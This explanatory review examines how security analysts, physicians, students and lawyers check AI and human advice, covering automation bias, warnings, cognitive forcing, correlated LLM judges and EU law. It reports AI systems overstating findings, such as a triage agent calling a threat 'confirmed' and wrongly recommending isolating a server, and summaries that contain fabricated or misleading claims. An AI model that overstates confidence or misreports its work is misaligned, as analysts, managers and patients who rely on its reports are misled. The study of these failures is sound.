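The first two claims are easy to check, and the raw records contain details that the agent's summary omits. One log line in the paper shows a connection to port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web traffic, although the agent described only encrypted connections. That may be harmless, because a line from the other log system shows the encrypted port. The record that links the network address to a computer also uses local time, which is five hours behind the time zone used in the alert. Networks often reassign addresses, so an analyst who missed the time difference could isolate the wrong person's laptop.

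The word "confirmed" came from the agent. Seventeen detections are a good reason for suspicion, but 78 products didn't flag the domain, and none flagged the server's numerical address. Some of the 17 may rely on the same published list as the software that raised the alert. If so, an analyst who treats the alert and the VirusTotal result as independent evidence could make the same mistake as the radiologists who counted one X-ray twice.

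The agent's six steps didn't include checking the computer itself or the owner's recent logins. An analyst would learn more from finding an unfamiliar program that starts whenever the computer does, or a login from another country, than from rereading the report. Banstola and colleagues present the case as a success but don't mention whether anyone found malware on the computer.

In another case, the agent was wrong. An alert warned that someone might be attacking a web server by hiding database commands in a request. Relying on the alert and on VirusTotal, the agent declared the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself. The request was for an ordinary image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which resembled a database command. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm.

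The agent's standing instructions, printed in the paper, tell it to inspect the traffic and not to rely too heavily on VirusTotal. Banstola and colleagues don't say whether they wrote this guidance before or after the mistake, which the analyst caught by telling the agent to re-examine the evidence.

### Summaries that analysts rejected and edited

When an investigation ends, an analyst writes a summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Kramer and colleagues tested whether AI could write these summaries, using 50 real incidents and 18 security analysts at Google. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash each incident's file without the final summary. Fifteen analysts then read some of the files and chose between two unlabelled summaries, the AI's and the one a colleague had written at the time.

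The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They said the AI's summary left out important details in 35% and contained inaccuracies in 42%. One AI summary implied that security software had stopped some malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. Another contained a made-up claim that a project's owner was improving security. Either summary might have led a manager to think the danger was over.

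These percentages count analysts' comments, so they exclude any error that nobody mentioned. The human summaries had gaps too, and analysts credited the AI with better detail in 41% of comparisons. The clearest difference was in accuracy, since analysts criticised the facts in the human summary only 4% of the time. The AI may have left out some details because it was told to write two or three sentences without technical words. The AI did worst on malware incidents, where analysts often want technical details and preferred the human summary 79% of the time.

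The error rates are also out of date. Kramer and colleagues ran the experiments in the second half of 2024, and Google has released several generations of Gemini since. Banstola and colleagues used a newer model from another company, but didn't measure how often its reports were wrong.

Google's analysts also edited 75 AI drafts and reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of them. Two analysts who hadn't taken part in the earlier experiments then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the human summary in 11%, and rated the two equally good in the rest.

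This is encouraging, but the comparison favours the edited drafts. Colleagues had written the originals during their normal work, possibly under time pressure, while the editors were paid participants who knew that researchers would examine their work. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 other summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment. The 77% also shows only that two experts liked the edited drafts. Kramer and colleagues didn't count the errors that remained after editing, so we don't know how many the editors missed.

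One analyst saw a reason to keep writing summaries by hand, because it forced them to step back and check that they had followed every lead and that the whole account made sense. An analyst who edits an AI draft checks the AI's work but may skip this review of their own investigation.

### Confident answers and inexperienced analysts

The Google analysts were unusually well qualified, and 12 of the 18 had more than ten years' experience. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested people with much less experience. It asked 34 volunteers to spot fraudulent emails, and 24 cybersecurity students and researchers, none of them professional analysts, to spot intrusions in network records. Participants worked both alone and with an LLM.

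With the LLM, people flagged fewer genuine emails by mistake and missed fewer intrusions. But they accepted its suggestions more readily when it sounded definite, whether or not it was right. For the intrusion task, Tariq and colleagues had told the assistant to treat every event as potentially malicious until proven otherwise, which should reduce missed attacks but could increase false alarms. Everyone in the intrusion group also worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and each person judged only four samples.

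*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) studied accuracy, resilience and reliance on AI in two exploratory focus groups, one with an LLM and one without. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025), the group with the LLM was better at routine tasks such as recognising fraudulent emails and ranking passwords by strength. The group's answers were less reliable when matching defences to complex threats, partly because members sometimes followed wrong suggestions.

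With only two groups, the difference may have come from who was in them. Still, the pattern is worrying for SOCs because analysts often most want help with the hardest incidents. Pekaric and colleagues also warn that LLMs can make people's thinking more alike, which matters in a SOC if a first-level analyst and the senior colleague who reviews the case consult the same model.

### Where analysts let AI act

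Security staff seem to discuss using AI to handle incidents more than they use it that way. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the posts that mentioned a use for LLMs, 43% concerned alerts and incidents. But among posts about uses that people had adopted, the share was 18%, compared with 28% for writing scripts and search queries and 26% for reports and other documents.

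Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt LLMs mainly for tasks they control and can check easily. That makes sense, since an analyst can try a script on test data, and someone who has just investigated an incident will notice many mistakes in a report about it. But some of these checks are less reliable than they look. For example, a search query can run without an error message and still miss the attack it was meant to detect.

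Posters rarely described letting AI act alone. In five posts, an AI system handled whole classes of routine alerts by itself. One security chief said theirs isolated computers and disabled suspicious accounts. More often, the AI suggested an action and a person approved it. Of 47 opinions about AI working without supervision, 41 were negative. One poster advised treating AI like an intern who may gather information but not touch anything critical.

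Nath and colleagues couldn't verify who the Reddit posters were, and people who discuss AI there may be keener on new tools than their colleagues. But records of actual use show a similar pattern. Singh and colleagues, cited by Banstola and colleagues, studied more than 3,000 queries that SOC analysts sent to LLMs over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted explanations, scripts and summaries, and seldom asked the model to decide for them.

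An AI system that only filters alerts determines what analysts never see, even though it may seem to have little autonomy. One Reddit poster praised a tool for reducing half a million alerts and events a month to one to three relevant alerts a day. An analyst can examine those thoroughly and still miss an attack among the discarded items, which would be an omission error. Suppose the tool wrongly discards one item in 10,000, or about 50 a month. Someone would have to check almost 30,000 randomly chosen discarded items to have a 95% chance of finding even one of these mistakes.

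### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Banstola and colleagues timed the work on eight real tickets, handling each one both by hand and with the agent. They report that the agent reduced the time by about 40%, although the times in their own table add up to a saving of 36%. The order mattered a great deal, as these averages from their figures show:

| Order | Minutes by hand | Minutes with the agent |
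|---|---|---|
| By hand first (4 tickets) | 15.9 | 6.9 |
| Agent first (4 tickets) | 10.4 | 10.0 |

People work faster the second time they handle a ticket because they already know much of the answer. First attempts alone took about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, which is still a useful saving. But that comparison is between four tickets and four different ones, and the two people who did the work had built the tool. They acknowledge that this biases the result.

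At Google, analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit an AI draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. Kramer and colleagues think participants may have spent much of this time reading the file, which both tasks required. In real work, the analyst would already know the incident, which would make both checking a draft and writing a summary from scratch quicker.

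Whether AI drafts save time depends on how often they are bad. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to write a summary and three to check a draft, and rewrites bad drafts from scratch. The average time with drafts is then 3 + 5q minutes, where q is the share of bad ones, so they save time only if fewer than 40% are bad. One Google analyst said the drafts worked very well when the facts were right, but took longer than starting afresh when the AI had made things up.

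The Reddit posters' experiences differed even more. One said AI had cut the time to sort an alert from about 45 minutes to under two. Another complained of spending nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Both could be right, since they used different tools for different work.

In May 2026, ISC2, a professional association that certifies security staff, surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. In its report, *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), 63% said they spent more time reviewing or validating AI output than a year earlier, and 65% said they spent more time deciding when to trust or act on its recommendations. The figures are respondents' own impressions, and they don't show that AI takes more time than it saves. Someone who uses AI for twice as many tasks will probably spend longer checking it, even if each task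 takes half as long.

The survey suggests that checking AI output is a burden for some respondents. Among people who said AI had increased their stress, 74% spent more time validating its output, compared with 57% of those who said it had reduced their stress. The checking may have caused the stress, or people in badly run teams may have had more of both. Of all respondents, 24% said their employers often or very often expected them to act on AI output without fully understanding how the AI had produced it.

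ISC2 also reports that 89% of respondents had seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisations. But it seems to have based this figure on a question about who is accountable for such outcomes, counting everyone except those who said they hadn't yet encountered one. Someone who knew their employer's policy could have answered without ever seeing a wrong outcome, so the true share may be lower.

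Measuring time alone can also reward bad checking. An analyst who had approved the agent's report on the supposed database attack after 30 seconds would have looked efficient, but the university would have taken a healthy server offline. Banstola and colleagues didn't report how many verdicts were right with and without the agent, so their trial can't show whether the faster work was equally careful.

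### The same mistake from a colleague

None of these studies measured whether analysts catch more errors when they think a person made them. Google's analysts compared summaries without being told who wrote them, and the other experiments had no human adviser. People may guess the source anyway. One Google analyst complained that a summary seemed to contain "many hallucinations", apparently believing an AI had written it, but a colleague had written it.

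A SOC would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because senior analysts already review cases that first-level analysts pass on. Researchers could give the senior analysts the mistaken report about the database attack, telling half that a student wrote it and half that the agent did. The researchers could record who opens the traffic log, how long each analyst takes and who would isolate the server. They would also need to include correct reports about real attacks.

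The Greek teachers' results can't replace this experiment, because the teachers had a list of right answers and weren't trying to stop an attack. Analysts also see false alarms from software every day, which might make them more suspicious of an AI's verdict than of a student's, or might just make them quicker to close any alert that the AI labels harmless.

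## What helps reviewers catch errors without rejecting good advice?

An analyst who rejects everything an AI system recommends will catch all of its errors, so catching more errors doesn't by itself make someone a better reviewer. Interventions should be judged on both the share of wrong advice that reviewers catch and the share of right advice that they reject. Some studies report only the first. Many also use a far higher share of wrong advice than reviewers usually see at work, which makes suspicion look more useful than it is.

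### A lesson that made students reject good answers

The obvious remedy is to teach people how AI goes wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers beside them, four of which were wrong.

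Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. If the same rates held for 100 pieces of advice of which ten were wrong, the lesson would prevent less than one wrong piece from being accepted and cause about 16 more right ones to be rejected.

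The experiment was small, and students who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list that left it out. Anyone who rejected a right answer therefore got the puzzle wrong, whereas a reviewer at work can reject a draft and still reach the same conclusion. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so short lessons don't always fail.

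Telling people to take their time may not help either. Students who took longer over answers rejected more of them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

### What a warning should say

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested shorter messages. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI system suggested a diagnosis for 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then diagnosed another 25 samples without the AI.

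In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated the warning and added a group that worked without AI.

There were only two possible diagnoses, so anyone who got a sample wrong had either followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Both numbers therefore follow from the published error rates:

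| Experiment and warning | Wrong advice followed, no warning | Wrong advice followed, with warning | Right advice rejected, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | 1–2% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 29% | 20% | about 1% |
| 2: general warning | 30% | 17% | 1–2% |
| 3: same general warning | 35% | 32% | about 1% |

Unlike the Estonian lesson, the warnings barely increased how often people rejected correct advice, probably because the pictures were easy to judge. In the third experiment, people without AI misdiagnosed only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong. Anyone who doubted the AI could check its diagnosis by looking at the cells, whereas a student who doubted ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle still had to solve the puzzle.

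Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. But the difference between 13% and 20% was not significant, and the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group only in the second half of the samples with AI. In the third experiment, the general warning made no significant difference while the AI was on.

Once the AI was off, warned participants got 15% of those samples wrong, unwarned participants 24%, and people who had never had AI 6%. This is weak evidence that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Vicente and Matute say it did protect them, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, is more pessimistic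 about warnings, although the first two experiments give some reason for hope.

More than 80% of the people who had AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors. On average, they guessed that about 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, close to the true 17%, but many still followed the wrong ones.

A more specific warning could have shown them where to look. Twenty of the 60 samples had a nearly even mix of colours, and all ten errors were among them. Someone told to recheck the nearly even samples would have looked at all ten errors, compared with three or four for someone who rechecked 20 samples at random. General advice to be sceptical gives people no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, so they can follow it only by doubting everything. An error rate is slightly more useful, because a reviewer who knows it and has found nothing wrong in 50 recommendations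 can infer that they have probably missed something.

Vicente and Matute didn't test a warning about close calls. But Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short written warning that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. The same reasoning applies to a colleague, so "Ms Schmid tends to overlook part-time jobs" is more useful to a recruiter than "people make mistakes".

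### A traffic light on each diagnosis

The most specific kind of warning comes with each recommendation. In a June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one on 72 physicians trained in the use of AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

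One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average of three LLMs' estimates of how likely the recommendation was to be right.

According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, which ran the trial, a light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and orange if it was above that but under 100%. It would be green only at 100%, which required all three models to be completely confident.

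Physicians who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), according to Qazi and colleagues. The scorers didn't know which group each physician was in. Wrong recommendations lowered scores by 14.0 points in the 2025 trial with similar physicians, so an improvement of 7.6 points would be valuable, but the interval also includes effects too small to matter much.

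The score covers the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and the next steps, so the 7.6-point difference doesn't measure how many more errors the physicians caught or whether they rejected more good advice. Rejecting good advice would generally have lowered their scores, so the benefits probably outweighed the harm in this trial. But half of the trial's recommendations were wrong, and the balance could be worse in a hospital where only one in 20 is wrong. The trial also can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the lights, because the same physicians saw both. Other researchers haven't yet repeated the trial.

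### When the rating models share the error

The registration lists the three rating models as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so ChatGPT was to help rate its own advice. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% and it gives a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5.1 rates the diagnosis at 98%, Gemini at 70% and Claude at 60%. The average is 76%, and the light is red. If Claude makes the same mistake as GPT-5.1 and rates the diagnosis at 95%, the average rises to about 88% and the light turns orange, even though Gemini's rating is still 70%.

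The trial probably understates this problem. The researchers added the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it hadn't made and may have detected some of them. It would be much less likely to flag its own mistakes.

More raters help less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLMs that judged other models' answers. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

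equivalent number = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

For ten judges, that gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 effective votes. Three judges with the same correlation would give about 2.1. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for another panel, whose best single model outperformed the whole panel.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. A hospital could test the lights on 200 old cases with known diagnoses and real ChatGPT errors, and count how many wrong recommendations get orange or green. Elastic could do the same with the AI review that triages its vulnerability reports. The lights could also rate a colleague's diagnosis. No model would then be rating its own output, though a model might still make the same mistake as the colleague.

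### Deciding before seeing the advice

Making reviewers decide before seeing the advice is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods that interrupt quick acceptance. The idea is that a teacher who has already written down a mark of 8 will find it harder to accept a colleague's or a machine's 5 without noticing the difference.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known early test, in which 199 people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, clicking a button or waiting 30 seconds.

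These three methods together reduced the share of wrong ingredients that people accepted from 64% to 48%. The fall for the full answer, which also included the replacement, was from 30% to 26% and was not significant. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people who had no AI still chose the right ingredient most often, at 49%, compared with 27% for people who had to answer, click or wait and 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately.

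Across all the meals, however, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing methods and 56% without them. If people did better with these methods when the AI was wrong but about the same overall, they must have done worse when it was right. A rough calculation from these averages puts their accuracy on those meals at 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three methods, so their results don't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

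Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They failed especially with people who don't enjoy demanding thought, who may need help most. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both approaches led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did, so physicians can benefit from AI without deciding first.

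Deciding before seeing the advice means doing much of the work twice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that people often dislike the methods that most reduce over-reliance because they find them frustrating or cumbersome. Deciding first therefore makes most sense when an error would be serious and the reviewer can form a useful opinion unaided. It should work for a colleague's advice too, as when a second examiner marks an essay before seeing the first examiner's mark.

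Reviewers using a chatbot should also avoid telling it their own first answer, because that answer may steer it toward a harmful recommendation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines this risk when physicians share their own assessment with an AI. If the chatbot agrees after being given the physician's diagnosis, its agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right.

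### Hiding who gave the advice

If labelling advice as human or AI-generated makes people too trusting or too suspicious, an organisation can remove the label. The recruiter would see "suitable" with a list of reasons, but not whether Ms Schmid or AI-Hire had written them.

The relabelling experiments suggest roughly how much hiding the machine label could help. If teachers treated an unlabelled mark like a colleague's, hiding the label from the Greek teachers would have removed about an eighth of the error they left in harsh marks. The experiment showed no clear benefit for lenient marks. Hiding the label might help much more in Klingbeil and colleagues' experiment, where people followed advice to cooperate when it came from an AI but not when it came from an expert.

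Hiding the label can also make reviewers less careful. Van Maanen and colleagues' participants spent longer on advice labelled as AI, and might not have done so without the label. Even without a label, reviewers may guess the source from the writing. The Google analyst, for example, mistook a colleague's summary for an AI's.

The main drawback of hiding the source is that reviewers lose useful information. A recruiter who finds a misread date but doesn't know that AI-Hire made the mistake won't think to look for it in other applications. One solution is to reveal the source only after the reviewer has checked the evidence and recorded a verdict. Someone else can record the source from the start so that the organisation can still trace errors. Hiding the source at first would also guard against undue deference to human advisers, for example when a junior doctor reviews a consultant's diagnosis.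 But a reviewer who needs to question the adviser will have to know the source sooner.

### Planting errors on purpose

An employer can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding advice with known errors to their ordinary work. Similarly, airport security software adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The employer also needs to include advice known to be right, to measure how much good advice reviewers reject.

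If a recruiter catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that she misses a large share of errors, but not to rank her against a colleague who catches 65%.

The choice of which errors to plant matters even more. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught most of the simple slips in greenhouse gas figures but missed most of the errors that depended on the reporting rules. An employer who planted only wrong digits would conclude that these workers were reviewing well. The best errors to plant are real ones discovered later, including some made by AI systems and some by colleagues.

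Planted errors can also give reviewers feedback that they don't usually get from their work. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, an assistant's earlier mistakes made students harder to persuade only if the students learned the right answers. So the employer should tell reviewers which planted errors they missed, preferably the same day.

Planting errors takes time, and someone has to remove every planted error before it can do harm. The practice can also damage trust if the employer uses it to catch people out, so the employer should announce it in advance, without saying which cases are planted. The method works for both human and AI advice, and using the same errors under both labels would show whether reviewers treat the two kinds of advice differently.

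### Giving each case to a person or a machine

In all of these measures, a person reviews an adviser's recommendation. Agarwal and colleagues' results instead supported giving most X-rays to either the AI or a radiologist alone, which also saves radiologists time on cases that the AI handles well.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who worked with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone either. But to decide which cases to give to AI alone, a hospital has to know how accurate the AI is on each kind of case, not just on average.

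Ordinary records may not show whether reviewers are catching errors without rejecting good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) studied more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, read by nearly 400 radiologists. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking so closely, and agreement alone can't show which.

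Follow-up scans offer a partial check. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't flagged and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of the later scans that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may have cleared some of the clots, and patients who have a second scan may differ from those who don't.

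Suppose a hospital lets the AI clear 10,000 scans a year without a radiologist. If it misses a clot in one scan out of 500, 20 patients go home undiagnosed, with no reviewer to catch the error. The hospital would have to compare that with the clots radiologists would have caught, the false alarms they would have raised and the other patients they could have seen. It would also need to keep testing the AI on cases with known answers. Removing a review step could also improve human review, for example by sending chest X-rays directly to a chest specialist instead of having a general radiologist read them first.

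### What developers ask of the adviser

Reviewers' work also depends on how the adviser presents its advice. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how each company wants its models to behave.

Anthropic wants Claude to express no more and no less confidence than it has, and to be honest about what it did and didn't do. Claude should also encourage only the kind of reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, it can give just the finished code to someone who only wants a working program, but should give more than that to someone trying to learn. OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. It ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer or no answer.

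A reviewer can't assume that a model achieves these aims. Even a model that often admits uncertainty may not help if it is no more likely to do so when it is wrong, and one that hedges on every answer gives the reviewer only another general warning. Suppose ten of 100 answers are wrong, and the model expresses doubt about seven of those and nine of the right ones. A reviewer who checks those 16 answers can find seven errors. If the model instead expresses doubt about half of its answers regardless of whether they are right, the reviewer has to check about 50 and can expect to find only five errors.

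There is little direct evidence that stated uncertainty improves review. One group in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues saw the AI's explanation, and also its confidence whenever that was low. This group did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. But Tariq and colleagues' results suggest that people respond to a model's tone, so a model that sounded unsure mainly when it was wrong could help them.

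The case for giving reviewers reasons they can check is stronger. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out from scratch. The LSAT experiment fits this pattern. Checkable reasons also fit Anthropic's aim that Claude make its work easy for people to oversee. AI-Hire should therefore quote the résumé line that contains the dates rather than add three paragraphs about the applicant's career.

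Giving people only part of an explanation, to make them think for themselves, seems to be less effective than giving them all of it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people used an AI's suggestions to look for the shortest route through a network or to correct short texts. They relied on wrong suggestions less when given a partial explanation than when given none, and least when given a full one. But a full explanation of a route is easy to check, so the result may not apply to advice about which applicant to hire.

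Developers could test whether their rules help by giving reviewers the same right and wrong advice in two forms, one with stated uncertainty and quoted evidence and one without. They could then measure how much of the right advice and how much of the wrong advice reviewers reject in each form. The test could also include a colleague's advice in both forms, since Ms Schmid can also say how sure she is and point to the line she relied on.

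## What do the law and professional rules require of reviewers?

Employers can usually decide whether to plant errors in advice or hide its source, but reviewers in some jobs have legal duties. Parts of EU law apply only when a machine gave the advice, but a lawyer's duty to check court filings applies whether a trainee or ChatGPT made the mistake.

### A duty to stay aware of automation bias

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that employers, schools, lenders and the police use. AI-Hire would almost certainly be one. The Act's rule on human oversight, available online as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee such a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Suppliers must also, to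 the same extent, enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

A supplier could perhaps satisfy the awareness clause with a training video and an on-screen notice. But general warnings had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments, and many participants who had noticed that the AI made mistakes still followed its wrong advice.

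The clause also covers only excessive reliance. Overseers who interpret output correctly should recognise good advice too, but Article 14 doesn't mention the opposite mistake of rejecting it. A supplier might still meet the awareness requirement if its warnings made recruiters turn away qualified applicants more often, as Puppart and Aru's lesson made students reject right answers more often.

Suppliers don't have to comply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products and mentions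 a grace period for some existing systems. The Commission's copy marks the passages that the amendment changed, and none are in Article 14.

### Two people to confirm one face

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Suppose a camera at a stadium matches a visitor with a photograph of someone banned for violence. The stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a steward recognised the visitor without the system, the AI Act would not require anyone else to confirm the match.

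Two checkers catch more false matches than one, but the gain is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both accept 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both accept almost 20%. Some correlation is likely, because the system picks out strangers who look alike and both checkers compare the same pictures. A second check can also block more true matches. If each checker independently rejects 5% of true matches and either can block one, together they block almost 10%.

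The Act's explanatory notes, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow the system's operator to be one of the two people. This saves staff, but the operator should not tell the second person their own decision, or the second check may become a formality.

The rule has a large exception. Police, border and asylum authorities do not need a second person where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. An exception for urgent cases makes sense because a delay could let a dangerous suspect get away. But a false match is especially harmful when it leads to an arrest.

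### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

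An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by saying that a machine only gives advice and somebody else decides. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the decisions.

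The judges did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges held that when a lender draws "strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the applicant an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank generally couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA may therefore produce such scores only if one of the exceptions applies.

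Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. That description resembles an acceptance rate, so it can't show whether bank staff read the files. A bank therefore can't assume that careful review by its staff takes the score outside Article 22. But if a human analyst read the same file and wrote "unlikely to repay", Article 22 would not apply to that opinion, however closely the bank followed it.

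The EU may still change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised a European Commission proposal to replace the article's prohibition, which has limited exceptions, with something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* then reported that a compromise draft by the member states had dropped this change. In April 2026, the member states' governments were still negotiating other parts of the proposal in the Council of the EU.

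### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Lawyers' professional rules mostly apply in the same way whether a person or an AI produced the advice. Solicitors Journal's *Can artificial intelligence be trusted for legal research?* lists the existing rules for solicitors in England and Wales, who must not mislead the court, may put forward only properly arguable statements, and remain accountable for the work. A solicitor who cites an invented case in a court filing can break these rules whether or not AI produced it.

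Two judges applied these duties in the English High Court case *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In *Ayinde*, a barrister still in training signed a court document that relied on five nonexistent cases. She denied that AI had invented them.

The judges found her explanation incoherent, according to 11KBW (2025), the chambers whose barrister represented the law centre that had instructed her. They concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and told the court something untrue. Either would have been serious enough to justify contempt proceedings, but the judges left her regulator to investigate whether she had told the truth.

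In the second case, a solicitor relied on his client's legal research without checking it. The client had used AI tools, legal search engines and other websites, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The solicitor had therefore received AI-generated advice from a person. A rule requiring him to check only AI research would have helped little if he didn't know how his client had found the cases.

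The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, whether they did the research themselves or relied on someone who had. They called this duty "no different from the responsibility of a lawyer who relies on" a trainee's work. They referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings against either.

American judges have also sanctioned lawyers for a colleague's use of AI. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow used ChatGPT to add citations to motions that a colleague had drafted, and nobody checked the citations before filing. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded both lawyers and the partner who led their team, removed all three from the case and referred them to the state bar, but she did not sanction the firm.

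### The same duty, but a different check

A lawyer has to know that each cited case exists and supports the argument, whether a trainee or a chatbot drafted the document, but the steps for checking differ. A trainee who works from law reports will seldom invent a case, but may misread one or overlook that a higher court has overturned it. The supervisor can ask how the trainee found the case and then read the relevant passage. With a chatbot's draft, it makes sense to look for each case in a reliable database first, and then read the passage just as carefully.

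The judges' requirement to consult authoritative sources for AI research means that supervisors must open every case a chatbot cites, though they probably don't do this for a trusted trainee. Since a supervisor often can't tell whether a trainee used AI, the safest course is to open every case in every draft.

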